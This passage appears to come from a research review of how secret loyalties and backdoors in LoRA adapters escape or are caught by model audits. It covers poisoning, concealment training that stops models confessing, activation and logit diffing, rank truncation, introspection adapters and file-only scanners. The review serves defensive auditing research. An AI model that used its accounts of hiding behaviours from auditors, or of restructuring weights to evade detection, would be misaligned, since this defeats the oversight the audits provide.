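Suppose that ρ_bd and ρ_eff are equal and that the base's matrix can stretch an input 50 times as much as the adapter's update can. The scale s must then exceed 50, but an α of 32 and a rank of 16 give a scale of only 2. In BERT and RoBERTa, Luong and Chen found that σ_Δ was far smaller than σ_pre in every layer. Turning up the scale after training eventually suppressed the backdoor, but a scale of 128 also made the model worse at its ordinary task.

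The formula comes from a simplified model with a single layer, so it is more useful for explaining the pattern than for predicting exact numbers. Luong and Chen also chose tasks that the poisoned models could already do fairly well, and an adapter that has little to learn stays weak. They designed a modified form of LoRA that cut the backdoor's success rate to about 10% or less in most tests, though in one test the backdoor still worked 75% of the time. Customers would need to know about the danger to have a reason to use this version.

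An update too weak to remove a backdoor can still wear away refusals. This is probably because ordinary training examples repeatedly train the model to comply with requests but never contain the trigger, so they don't push the model to change its response to it. Qi and colleagues also suspected that safety training makes only fairly superficial changes to a model. If this is right, a customer's adapter can remove refusals that the auditor measured while preserving a backdoor that the auditor missed.

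Secret loyalties might behave differently from these backdoors. Luong and Chen's triggers were fixed words or sentences, each tied to a single wrong answer. A loyalty that depends on the model's judgement of a situation could be easier for an adapter to disrupt, because the adapter changes how the model handles many kinds of conversation. But an auditor should not count on this, since there is no reason to expect a customer's adapter for summarising invoices to disrupt a preference for one politician.

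### Three places a loyalty could be

What a base audit is worth therefore depends on where the loyalty is.

| Location of the loyalty | Audit of the base alone | Audit with the adapter on | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The adapter | Cannot find it | Could find it | Users of that adapter |
| The base model | Could find it | Could find it | Potentially everyone, whatever adapter they use |
| Only the combination | Cannot find it | Could find it, if the auditor tests that exact combination | Users of that combination |

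Even a perfect audit of the base model won't find a loyalty that is in the adapter. Forethought described the same weakness for whole models in January 2026. If a company audits its models but can't reliably stop someone from swapping a deployed one, the easiest way to get a secretly loyal AI is probably to swap in an unaudited model that has been fine-tuned or prompted to be loyal. The author suspected that frontier AI companies were in this position, and called it purely an information security problem that better auditing techniques cannot solve. That is slightly too pessimistic for adapters, because a provider can audit each file before loading it. These audits help only if the provider controls what its servers load.

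A base audit is meant to find a loyalty in the base model. This is the most serious of the three cases, because the loyalty could reach every customer, and Luong and Chen's results suggest that customers' adapters would not reliably remove it. For example, in *Secret-Loyalty Model Organisms*, Shamsi released small Qwen models that covertly prefer one soft-drink brand over its rival. Shamsi merged the preference into the base weights, so there is no separate adapter to find. In some versions, the preference appears whenever a relevant topic comes up.

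In others it stays dormant until something puts the model into a particular internal state. These are close to the third case. If an adapter supplied that state, an auditor who tested only the base would see an ordinary model, and an auditor who examined the adapter's training data might see nothing about soft drinks. The same thing can happen between adapters. *Colluding LoRA* (2026) and *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) both show that parts that look harmless alone can be harmful together.

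### How many audits it would take

Suppose a provider offers 50 adapters for one base model. Auditing each with the base takes 50 audits. If customers may also use any two adapters together, there are

(50 × 49) / 2 = 1,225

possible pairs, so the total is 1,275. Allowing three at a time would add another 19,600. Each new adapter then needs one audit by itself and one with every existing adapter, so the fifty-first would need 51 audits even if nobody ever used more than two at once. A new version of the base model would mean starting again, because every combination would then be a different function.

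The audits take many conversations if they have to find a narrow loyalty. At the earlier estimate of 50,000 conversations per adapter, auditing 50 adapters would take 2.5 million conversations. Auditing each adapter alone and each pair would mean 1,275 audits and, at the same rate, nearly 64 million conversations. Some base models at Company X had hundreds of adapters, and 300 adapters make 44,850 pairs.

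The simplest way to reduce the number of audits is to forbid combining adapters. If the server applies at most one adapter per request and rejects merged adapters unless they are audited separately, 50 adapters need 50 audits. This is somewhat less convenient for customers, but a provider that allows any combination can't honestly say it has checked what it serves.

Fifty audits are manageable if software does most of the auditing. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that receives the base model, the fine-tuned model and the training data, uses tools to investigate, and gives the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10. The agent is told to check whether the fine-tuned model still refuses harmful requests, whether its harmful answers are specific enough to be useful, and whether bad behaviour spreads beyond one subject. It may check other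 things too, but none of the listed checks is about whether the model favours somebody, so a provider worried about secret loyalties would have to add one.

Even an audit of the exact model being served can miss hidden behavior. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to drop its refusals only when a request contained a secret phrase. Without the phrase, it gave the most harmful kind of answer on 4.2% of their test requests, not far above the original model's 1.8%, and most auditors would have passed it. With the phrase, it did so on 63.3%. Auditing with the adapter on is better than auditing without it because it tests the model that is actually served, but either audit can miss a loyalty that appears only under a narrow activation condition.

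### What a base audit is good for

Auditing the base model is still worthwhile because hundreds of adapters may share it. If the audit is thorough enough to show that a loyalty in the base is unlikely, investigators who see suspicious behaviour can concentrate on the adapter, the instructions in the prompt and the rest of the system, which can save a lot of work.

A trusted base also gives auditors something to compare an adapted model with. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) located the internal direction associated with refusing in Llama-3.1-8B, then measured how far different adapters moved it. An adapter trained on a clean task moved it moderately, and five adapters with different backdoors moved it substantially further. The test required a trusted base model but no knowledge of the triggers. It is less clear whether such a shift would stand out among real adapters, because the comparison included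 only one clean adapter. Han and Takahashi found that the refusal direction in ordinary public versions of the same Llama model ranged from almost unchanged to almost unrelated to the original.

Both benefits depend on how good the base audit was. If the auditor missed a loyalty in the base, the adapted model has it too, and comparing the two models will not reveal it. A clean comparison would then make people more confident in a compromised model. The comparison also has to use the exact base version that the server runs with the adapter, since a slightly older one would mix the developer's own updates with the adapter's changes.

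The defence of base audits therefore supports a smaller claim than the one most customers care about. A base audit can make it unlikely that a covert loyalty is hidden in the base model, and it can give later auditors a starting point, but it can't replace their audits.

### What an auditor could honestly certify

Banerjee and Aarne say an AI system has "integrity" if its weights, training data, and training and serving infrastructure are free of tampering. They list model auditing as one of four ways to protect it, alongside securing the infrastructure, checking the training data and monitoring the deployed system. A certificate for a base model relies on auditing alone and covers only some of the weights that may produce an answer. An auditor could still make the certificate useful by being exact about three things.

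An audit certificate should say what the auditor tested. It should identify the weights by a fingerprint, because a name such as "version 3" can stay the same when the files change. It should also state that no adapter was on, and give the standing instructions and settings used in the tests. Without these details, a customer cannot tell whether the certificate applies to the service they are buying.

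The value of a clean audit also depends on how thoroughly the auditor looked. No current audit can establish that a model has no secret loyalty. An auditor could instead list the principals and situations tested, the kind of access they had, and how often the same methods found loyalties planted in model organisms. If the methods found two planted loyalties out of ten, a buyer should know that before relying on a clean result.

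An audit of the base model covers only the model with no adapter on. An auditor who tested only the base can't promise that it will keep its refusals with an adapter on, or that the adapter has no loyalty of its own. If the auditor also tested adapters, the certificate should list each one by its fingerprint and include which combinations, if any, were tested. If the certificate lists fifty adapters and the provider adds another, it remains accurate for the base and those fifty, but the provider should not show it to the new adapter's users as evidence about the answers they will get.

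## Does comparing the model with and without its adapter reveal what was trained in?

An auditor who has both the base model and the adapter can run the same text through the model with the adapter on and then with it off. Apart from rounding, every difference between the two runs comes from the adapter. Researchers call this kind of comparison model diffing.

Comparing the model's answers with and without the adapter would usually reveal little, because a narrow loyalty shows only under its activation condition. Researchers therefore compare the two models' internal values, or the scores they give to words that neither model wrote. They also remove part of the adapter, or train the model to describe what the adapter taught it. Other methods examine only the adapter's file, without running the model.

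### AuditBench: auditing without the base model

AuditBench shows how well an investigator does without this comparison, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not give their investigator the base model. They made all 56 models, four for each of 14 behaviours, by training rank-64 adapters for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They trained half on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which researchers had observed the behaviour, and the other half on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.

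The team then trained the models not to confess. An automated interrogator drew out confessions, and another model rewrote the answers to remove them. The team trained a second adapter on the rewritten answers and added its weights to those of the first. A stronger version of this training also penalised the original confessions. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, without the second adapter, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the conversation-trained models on about 9%. The stronger version cut both rates to about 2% or less.

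The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which questioned each model at length and then submitted its ten guesses. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary conversation | Runs in which a guess was right |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations that Petri had held with the model | 30.9% |
| Starting the model's reply, having it write the user's side, or dropping the chat format | 34.5% to 35.0% |
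| The same three techniques, with a helper model writing many varied prompts | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| A tool that pushed the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Success rates varied widely between models. Averaged across all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on document-trained models with weaker concealment training, but 22.2% of the time on conversation-trained models with stronger concealment training. On the latter group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

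Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the investigator, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the investigator barely used the tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered a way to drop the chat format, it never tried it. Sometimes the tool distracted the investigator, as when models pushed towards honesty admitted to faults they did not have and it pursued them. The investigator also misread evidence. One model had learned to become much peppier as a conversation went on, and Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm, but the investigator took it for flattery. A comparison with the base model could fail in the same ways, so its value depends partly on how well the investigator uses and interprets it.

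### The loyalty in AuditBench

One of the 14 behaviours is a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues list it among the behaviours that ordinary prompting often failed to bring out. The 35.5% average probably overstates how well conversation exposes a loyalty, because it includes behaviours such as flattery and self-promotion, which appear in nearly every reply and which the investigator found reliably.

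The loyalty was also one of six behaviours the team used while developing its tools. Two of the four loyalty models were in that development set, so the tools may perform better on them than on a loyalty the team had never seen.

The result for another behaviour, "contextual optimism", is more informative. A model with this behaviour gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The behaviour does not advance a principal's interests, but like Lamerton and Roger's loyalty it depends on who the user is. Ordinary conversation rarely exposed it, and none of the tools that examine a model's internals helped. The method that worked was to have a helper model set up many situations and the audited model write the user's side. The audited model invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the investigator followed up. This found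 the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, both with the weaker concealment training.

Lamerton and Roger's auditors got far less from having the model write the user's side of the conversation, but only a full description of the loyalty counted as a success. That may explain much of the difference, since an investigator who can treat an odd detail as a clue has an easier task.

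### Activation differences on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did give their investigator the comparison. They found that training on one narrow subject shifts a model's activations even when it reads text on something else. Their method has four steps:

1. Run 10,000 passages of ordinary web text through the base model and the fine-tuned model.
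2. At a middle layer, subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's for each of the first five tokens.
3. Average each difference over all the passages.
4. Translate the averages into words, using techniques that show which tokens a direction inside the model favours.

Averaging the activation differences across passages separates a constant shift from the effects of particular passages. Suppose each activation has two numbers, and the fine-tuned model differs from its base by (1, 2) on one passage and (1, −2) on another. The average is (1, 0), which keeps the shift common to both passages and cancels the one that depended on the passage.

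One of the test models had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. Its average difference translated into tokens that included "cat" and "kitty". Minder and colleagues also added a magnified copy of the difference back into a model while it generated text, which made its answers resemble the training data. With this change, the model trained on number sequences mentioned cats when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

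They gave these activation results to an investigator running on GPT-5, which could also put up to five prompts to both models. It identified the general subject of the training for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models. An investigator with 50 prompts but no activation results did so for 39%. Exact details were harder to identify: the investigator with activation results scored at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the one without.

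The likely cause is overfitting. If every training example is about cake, a constant push towards cake reduces the model's errors on all of them. Minder and colleagues tested this by replacing the shifted part of the activations with the base model's values. The models then did worse on their training documents, and two of the three did better on ordinary text.

The same explanation suggests that unrelated training data can make the trace disappear. Adding one unrelated document for every ten training documents weakened it considerably. With equal numbers of each, no investigator averaged above 2 out of 5, roughly the score for naming only the general subject. Lamerton and Roger's diluted models were trained on 7 to 31 ordinary conversations for every loyal one. Nobody has tried activation differences on those models, but these results give little reason to expect a readable trace.

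### Words the model almost says

Before a model chooses its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. A fine-tuned model may raise the score of a telling word without raising it enough for the word to appear. Suppose only two words could come next. The base model gives the ordinary one a score of 6 and the name of a company a score of −2, so the name has about a 1 in 3,000 chance. If an adapter raises the name's score to 1, its chance is still only about 1 in 150. Someone reading the answers would probably notice nothing unusual, but the three-point rise is easy to spot by comparing the two models' scores.

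*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) searches for what was trained in by running the base and fine-tuned models on 1,000 ordinary texts. At each of the first 30 positions in a text, it records the 100 tokens whose scores rose most after fine-tuning, then ranks all tokens by how often they appear in these lists. The auditor needs the full set of scores from both models, but not their internals.

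Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with activation differences on models whose training data contained up to two unrelated documents for every relevant one. At every ratio, Diff Mining found more relevant words and helped the investigator more. These mixtures were still far less diluted than Lamerton and Roger's.

Kocher and colleagues also tested a model with many hidden behaviours, which Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic had designed for an auditing contest in 2025. Three of four human teams in the contest worked out the model's hidden aim. The model has 52 false beliefs about what earns a high score in training, such as that recipes should contain chocolate whether or not it belongs there, and it was trained further to hide them. On an open copy of the model, one pass of Diff Mining produced words related to at least a third of these beliefs. "Chocolate" was among the top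 ten words, and several versions of "AI" pointed to the theme connecting all the beliefs.

The choice of text affected what came up. One belief concerned colour words in Spanish answers, and colour words appeared only when Kocher and colleagues used Spanish or multilingual text. To look for a loyalty that depends on the subject, an auditor could run the same comparison on articles about elections, procurement or other topics a principal might care about. This would be much less work than holding 50,000 conversations, though the auditor would still have to choose the right subjects.

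A simple ranking mixes several behaviours, so Kocher and colleagues also grouped words whose scores tended to rise in the same places. They tried this on a model that had learned false facts about cake baking and code comments. One group was mostly about baking and another mostly about code. A third was almost entirely fragments in capital letters, left over from headings in the invented training documents. An auditor would therefore have to recognise some groups as accidents of training.

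### Cutting the update to its strongest direction

Another way to use the adapter is to switch on only part of it. The paper *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, does this with singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into separate directions and sorts them by strength. For a LoRA update it gives

sBA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

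In each term, v is the input direction the term responds to, u is the pattern it adds to the output, and σ, the singular value, is its strength. Rank truncation keeps only the strongest term of every matrix in the adapter.

Here is a small update with singular values 5 and 1, followed by its truncated version:

| | First input number | Second input number |
|---|---|---|
| Full update, first output number | 3 | 0.8 |
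| Full update, second output number | 4 | −0.6 |
| Truncated update, first output number | 3 | 0 |
| Truncated update, second output number | 4 | 0 |

The columns of the full update are at right angles because 3 × 0.8 + 4 × (−0.6) = 0, so their lengths, 5 and 1, are the singular values. Truncation drops the shorter column.

Suppose the first input number is large when the conversation concerns foreign policy, and the second is large when the user asks about hidden aims. For a policy question, (1, 0), the full and truncated adapters both add (3, 4). For a question about hidden aims, (0, 1), the full adapter adds (0.8, −0.6), which in this example is the trained denial. The truncated adapter adds nothing, so the answer isn't suppressed. For a question about the model's aims in foreign policy, (1, 1), the full adapter adds (3.8, 3.4) and the truncated one adds (3, 4). Truncation therefore removes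 the training that concealed the slant but leaves the slant in place.

Nobody has confirmed that a real adapter's strongest direction holds the behaviour and its weaker ones the concealment, and the two may not separate so neatly. The method still worked very well on some AuditBench models. A GPT-5 investigator read each truncated model's answers to 15 general questions about unusual traits, then made ten guesses. It was right 85% to 98% of the time for document-trained models, but only 18% to 38% of the time for conversation-trained ones.

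The high figures are a smaller advance than they appear. Haiku 4.5 had already reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups of document-trained models without the base model, by dropping the chat format and using a helper to write prompts. Part of any difference may also be due to using GPT-5 as the investigator instead of Haiku 4.5.

The poor results on conversation-trained models matter more for loyalties, since Lamerton and Roger also trained their models on conversations. Truncation can at best restore a model to its state before the concealment training, and the conversation-trained models rarely described their behaviour even then. They may never have learned to describe it. Lamerton and Roger did not train their models to conceal anything, so truncation would have no concealment training to undo.

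AuditBench also suits the method because each model has a single planted behaviour and the concealment began as a separate adapter. On the model with 52 false beliefs, keeping one direction revealed none of them, and keeping two or three directions revealed three. The method did well on obvious behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong, but badly on those that appear only in particular contexts, such as planting hidden messages in training data written for other models.

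The ICML paper's second method, adversarial decoding, magnifies the differences between the two models' scores during text generation, so that suppressed words appear in the output. It performed as well as truncation, and it can also work without the base model by comparing the suspect model with a reference that has a safety prompt. That would help a customer who has only the merged model.

### Training a model to describe its adapter

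An auditor can also apply their own adapter alongside the suspect one and ask the combined model what it learned. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained such an adapter in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. They made 4,760 rank-1 adapters, each causing a model to bring up one topic when the user's message began with a secret code. They trained the reporting adapter to name the topic for 4,660 of these and tested it on the other 100.

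With the reporting adapter, the model's answers scored 4.76 out of 5 on average, although nobody gave it the trigger codes. Answers to the same question without the adapter scored 1.21, and answers to twenty ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter did almost as well, scoring 4.66 and 4.58, when the researchers hid the topics behind another kind of trigger.

Goel and colleagues trained another reporting adapter to recover a news headline from adapters trained on stories about the same event. A reporting adapter trained for either this task or the earlier one was essentially useless for the other.

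Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used much more varied training material in *Introspection Adapters*. They built nearly 700 models in eight categories, including backdoors, harmful role-play and quirks that rarely appeared. They also trained the reporting adapter to prefer true reports to plausible but false ones. The largest gains came from using bigger models. In the Qwen3 family, accuracy on new models from the same categories rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% at 14 billion.

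On AuditBench, which was not used to train the reporting adapter, an investigator using the adapter succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues give 53% for the next-best tool, but that figure seems to be from before Sheshadri and colleagues corrected an error in their own training data. The error had taught many of the models with stronger concealment training to write the user's next message as well as their own. After the correction, the best other tool reached 58%, so the reporting adapter's lead may be slight. It is more impressive that the adapter correctly described the hidden behaviour at least some of the time for 50 of the 56 models.

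It also revealed 16 of the 52 beliefs in the contest model, which disclosed only two by itself. It did not reveal the aim behind them, to please the scoring system. Testing a loyal model might likewise reveal several small preferences but not the principal behind them.

The reporting adapter's main weakness is that it tends to make a model claim behaviours from the adapter's training set even when the model has none of them, especially if it is the plain base model. An auditor with both files could ask the same questions with the suspect adapter on and off, and discount any claim that appears both times. Shenoy and colleagues used a similar comparison for two models that other researchers had trained to deliberately underperform on tests. The reporting adapter made these models claim such behaviour in 33.0% of answers, compared with 15.8% for similar AuditBench models without that behaviour.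 Ten earlier detection methods had failed on the same two models.

*Split Personality Training* instead uses an extra adapter to create an "honest persona", which the auditor switches on after the model answers as usual. The persona reviews the answer with access to the model's internal state, and it was 96% accurate on the model with 52 false beliefs. Because the persona reviews a particular answer, the auditor may still need to find a question that activates the loyalty.

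### Which comparison works on which backdoor

Until late 2026, researchers had tested these methods on different models and scored them in different ways. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested several of them on the same five backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. The methods included activation differences, Diff Mining and a comparison of the weights themselves. The weight comparison takes the strongest directions of the update, as rank truncation does, and translates them into words. Its best version used a translation that accounts for how later layers transform each direction.

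For each method, they checked how high a word naming the hidden behaviour ranked in a list of 72,558 words. Rank 1 means an auditor reading the list would see that word first. They also trained a version of each backdoor to leave no trace of those words in ordinary text. In the table, the first number is the rank for the ordinary backdoor and the second is for this version.

| Hidden behaviour | Best weight comparison | Activation differences | Diff Mining |
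|---|---|---|---|
| One hateful sentence, after a set string | 2, then 3 | 267, then 8,387 | 2, then 789 |
| Remarks about whales, after a set string | 1, then 1 | 131, then 13,983 | 1, then over 8,000 |
| Criticism of Elon Musk, whenever a user mentions him | 20, then 1 | 2,209, then 2,864 | 116, then 31,740 |

Diff Mining was as good as any other method on the simplest backdoors, but both it and activation differences depend on the backdoor leaving a trace when the model processes ordinary text. Once training had removed that trace, they mostly failed to detect the behaviour. The weight comparison was unaffected. It ranked a relevant word in its top ten in 11 of 12 tests, missing only the ordinary Musk backdoor.

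The weight comparison can also miss what was trained in, because it examines only some of the matrices in each layer and depends on how the weights are arranged as well as on what they compute. When Petrowitsch and colleagues changed how the whale backdoor was stored, the weight comparison no longer detected it, while activation differences and Diff Mining detected it at least as easily as before. An adapter's maker normally chooses which matrices to adapt, so an innocent choice could cause the same failure. Petrowitsch and colleagues advise auditors to use methods from both families, since none of the methods they tested withstood every attempt at concealment.

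The Musk backdoor is the closest of the five to a secret loyalty, because it concerns one named person and has no fixed wording. It is hostile to him, but a principal might well want a rival disparaged. Petrowitsch and colleagues also searched the weights for what the model had learned to react to, and "musk" came first, a result that would tell an auditor whom to ask about.

For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control on the same prompts with normal answers. Musk's name alone would not show that anything was wrong, because it also ranked high for the control trained to discuss him neutrally. Critical words did not rank high for that control, so in this case the two searches together distinguished the hostile model from the neutral one.

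Comparing the weights did not always reveal what was trained in. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests after a trigger. In the version trained with LoRA, the comparison ranked a refusal word first, but the control ranked refusal words just as high. The comparison showed that training had changed how the model refuses, but not whether a trigger turned the refusals off.

### Why real adapters may be harder to read

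Poisoned examples made up between 20% and 50% of the training data in all five of these backdoors. An attacker who hides a loyalty inside a customer service adapter might use a far smaller share. The strongest directions and most frequent words would then mostly describe customer service, and the loyalty would rank lower. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test this. Minder and colleagues warn that narrowly trained models are probably easier to read than realistic ones, and they found little or no trace of ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects.

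Some innocent adapters would look suspicious under every one of these methods. The furniture retailer's name, for example, should appear near the top of the list whether its adapter runs on its own website or on the supposedly independent one. An auditor can learn from the comparison whom the adapter favours, but not whether its readers know about the bias. For that the auditor needs the adapter's declared purpose, and words on the list that don't fit that purpose would suggest a hidden loyalty. A politician's name is much harder to explain in an adapter for summarising invoices than in one for a campaign office.

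It is also unclear how well the techniques work when fine-tuning has changed every weight. Goel and colleagues' reporting adapter, trained only on rank-1 adapters, did well on fully fine-tuned versions of a Gemma model but noticeably worse on those of a Qwen model of the same size. Nobody has established whether rank truncation works outside LoRA. The limitation does not apply to every method, since the weight comparison did find backdoors in fully fine-tuned models. It also matters less for adapters than for whole models, because a LoRA update always has low rank.

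Comparing the two models does not reliably reveal a loyalty in the base, but trained self-report is a partial exception. Shenoy and colleagues planted two AuditBench behaviours in a base model, then trained the reporting adapter on it without giving the adapter any information about them. With the adapter, the model still described the behaviours correctly in 8% to 10% of answers, compared with 22% to 26% when they were in a separate adapter added later and 0% without the reporting adapter. An auditor can make up for the low rate by asking a hundred times, but it is harder to separate the true reports from the false ones without a clean model for comparison.

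## Can a harmful adapter be spotted from its file alone?

Comparing a model with and without its adapter requires running an untrusted file. A host with fifty adapters can do that under controlled conditions, but Hugging Face has hundreds of thousands, and a site of that size would rather screen each file on arrival without running it. An adapter file contains little more than matrices, so researchers have looked for signs of a backdoor in the matrix values. One test described below takes less than a second per adapter on an ordinary processor, so a single machine could screen 100,000 adapters in little more than a day.

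### What there is to measure

A scanner can summarise an adapter's update in four numbers. Three come from the update's singular values, which are the strengths of its separate directions. Size is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, concentration is the strongest direction's share of the total, and entropy measures how evenly the strength is spread. The fourth number, kurtosis, comes from the entries of the update itself and is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest.

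Two rank-4 updates of the same size can look very different on the other measures:

| | Update 1 | Update 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 8, 0, 0, 0 |
| Size | 8 | 8 |
| Share of the strongest direction | 25% | 100% |
| Entropy | 1.39 | 0 |

A scanner that measured only size could not distinguish these. Concentrated changes seemed a promising sign of a backdoor because a simple backdoor links one trigger to one response, and training might store that link in one or two strong directions. An adapter trained to answer varied questions would probably spread its changes more evenly.

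The raw numbers in the file are a poor thing to scan, because many different pairs of A and B produce the same update. Suppose a rank-1 adapter has the column (2, 4) as B and the row (3, 1) as A. Their product has the rows (6, 2) and (12, 4). Halving B to (1, 2) and doubling A to (6, 2) gives exactly the same product. At higher ranks there is much more freedom, since for any invertible r × r matrix G

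(BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA

An attacker could change every number in an adapter file without changing any of the model's answers. A blocklist of known bad files would miss the rewritten copy, and a classifier trained on the raw numbers might learn how people wrote their files instead of what the adapters do.

Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, solve this by converting every adapter to a standard form:

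1. Split B into Q_B R_B, and A turned on its side (Aᵀ) into Q_A R_A. The columns of each Q are at right angles and have length 1, and each R is a small r × r matrix.
2. Multiply R_B by R_Aᵀ to get a core matrix M, which is also r × r.
3. Apply singular value decomposition to M. Its singular values are those of BA, and multiplying its directions by Q_B and Q_A gives the directions of BA.

Every pair that produces the same update is reduced to the same form, once a fixed rule sets the signs of the directions. The method is also fast, because for a rank-16 adapter it decomposes a 16 × 16 matrix instead of one with thousands of rows. In Han and colleagues' test, it took 0.8 milliseconds, compared with 73 for the direct calculation.

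Han and colleagues then trained a model to predict an adapter's properties from its standard form. For adapters that answer science questions, it predicted accuracy to within about a third of a percentage point on average. It did much worse at identifying which emotions an adapter's training text expressed, with an AUC of 0.61. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They did not look for backdoors, and they warn against treating such tools as definitive judgements of a model's intent or safety.

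### Classifiers trained on known backdoors

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, did look for backdoors. They described each adapter with 20 numbers, five for each of the four attention matrices in one layer: the four measures above and the largest singular value. For each of three base models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B), they trained a classifier on 400 harmless and 100 poisoned adapters. The classifier scores an adapter with a weighted sum of the 20 numbers. It made no mistakes on 50 new harmless and 50 new poisoned adapters per base model.

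The test conditions favored the detector. Every adapter had rank 16 and changed a single late layer, whereas real adapters usually change many. The new adapters came from the same data sets and used the same two kinds of trigger as the ones the detector had learned from. In early layers, poisoned and harmless adapters were much harder to tell apart. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assumed that the attacker does not know about the detector, and they say its robustness against one who does is an open problem.

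The most useful statistic was concentration for Qwen, kurtosis for Llama and entropy for Gemma, so a hub would need a separate classifier for each base model, each trained on hundreds of labelled adapters. Translating an adapter's strongest direction into words sometimes exposed the planted response. When poisoned examples made up 5% of the training data, a telltale word ranked about fifth on average, but at 1% it was usually missing from the top 20.

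*PEFTGuard* (2024) instead trains a classifier on the adapter's weights as a whole. On adapters for Llama-2-7B, it was 100% accurate on two sets with poisoned instruction data. On adapters that sort news stories by topic, it was 98.3% to 100% accurate against four kinds of attack. These scores are as impressive as the 20-number method's, but both methods may do well only on attacks like those in their training sets.

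### A weight test that stopped working on a larger model

Travis Lelle examined that question in the most detail in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*. The adapters in this study labelled users' messages as harmless or as prompt injections, which are texts meant to make an AI system ignore its instructions.

Lelle trained rank-16 adapters for the 1.5B Qwen 2.5 model on 546 labelled messages, and added a few injections that cited an internet standard as a trigger and were falsely labelled "harmless". With 25 such examples, the adapter let through every injection containing the trigger, while still judging about 96% of ordinary messages correctly. With ten or fewer, it let almost none through. Between those numbers, the outcome depended heavily on chance, including which messages Lelle poisoned.

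The 7B Qwen model was easier to attack. Fifteen poisoned examples let through 96% of the triggered injections, compared with 31% at 1.5B.

The backdoor also responded to more than the exact trigger. With 50 poisoned training examples, citing other standards from the same series activated it 96% of the time, but citing other organisations' standards in the same format activated it only 17% of the time. A tester who tried a range of official-looking citations could easily miss the series that reliably activates it.

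Lelle first built a test that runs the model. It puts each of 21 phrases in front of known injections and records how many get through. The test scores each adapter by the average success rate across all phrases and by the gap between that average and the most successful phrase's rate. Either score perfectly separated 30 poisoned adapters from 4 clean ones, even without the exact trigger, as long as some phrases cited the same series of standards as the trigger. Without any such phrase, the average caught 26 of the 30 and the gap caught 25, with no false alarms.

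The test also worked on other models. With the thresholds from the 1.5B model, it correctly sorted one clean and six poisoned adapters for the 7B model, and one clean and three poisoned adapters for the 1B version of Llama 3.2. The Llama result was partly luck, because the backdoor had become tied to the first word of the trigger, a common word that also began several of the test phrases. Lelle then tried a longer trigger made mostly of common words. When none of the test phrases resembled it, the gap was useless and the average clearly caught only two of three poisoned adapters.

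The second test needs only the file. It calculates the size of the update to each of the adapter's 196 matrices, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions, and measures how much these sizes vary. The table gives the range of that variation in ten-thousandths.

| Base model | Clean adapters | Poisoned adapters | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 1.024 to 1.052 (4 adapters) | 1.062 to 1.119 (30 adapters) | 1.000 |
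| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.578 to 0.632 (4 adapters) | 0.573 to 0.642 (19 adapters) | 0.645 |

At 1.5B, the ranges for clean and poisoned adapters don't overlap, though only about 1% separates them, while at 7B the poisoned range covers the clean one. Lelle traced the failure to the random numbers from which each adapter's training starts. Poisoning shifted the statistic by about four times the normal variation between clean adapters at 1.5B, but by only a quarter of that variation at 7B. Collecting more clean adapters would not help, because their range already covers most of the poisoned ones. Lelle tried 19 statistics of this kind, and none had an AUC above 0.70 on the larger model.

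On Llama, the variation between matrices was again useless, but the average size of the update perfectly separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones. This is weak evidence, because with only three of each, a statistic unrelated to poisoning would separate them perfectly one time in ten, and there were 19 statistics to choose from.

Thresholds also depend on rank. The threshold for rank 16 flagged none of the poisoned adapters at rank 8 and every adapter, clean or poisoned, at rank 32. This problem is easier to fix, because an adapter's settings file normally gives its rank.

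Lelle's results conflict with those of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. In Lelle's adapters, size was the best sign of poisoning and concentration was close to useless. In the other study, size was the weakest of the measures. The most likely explanation is where the backdoor was. Lelle's adapters changed the feed-forward layers as well as the attention layers, and the backdoor depended mainly on the feed-forward ones. Replacing the output of one kind of feed-forward matrix with a clean adapter's, across four later layers, cut the trigger's success from 73% to 3%. Doing the same with an attention matrix never brought it below 47%. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had adapted only attention matrices, so their backdoors could only be there. Either scanner would suit some of the adapters uploaded to a hub and not others.

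### Models that read weights and answer questions

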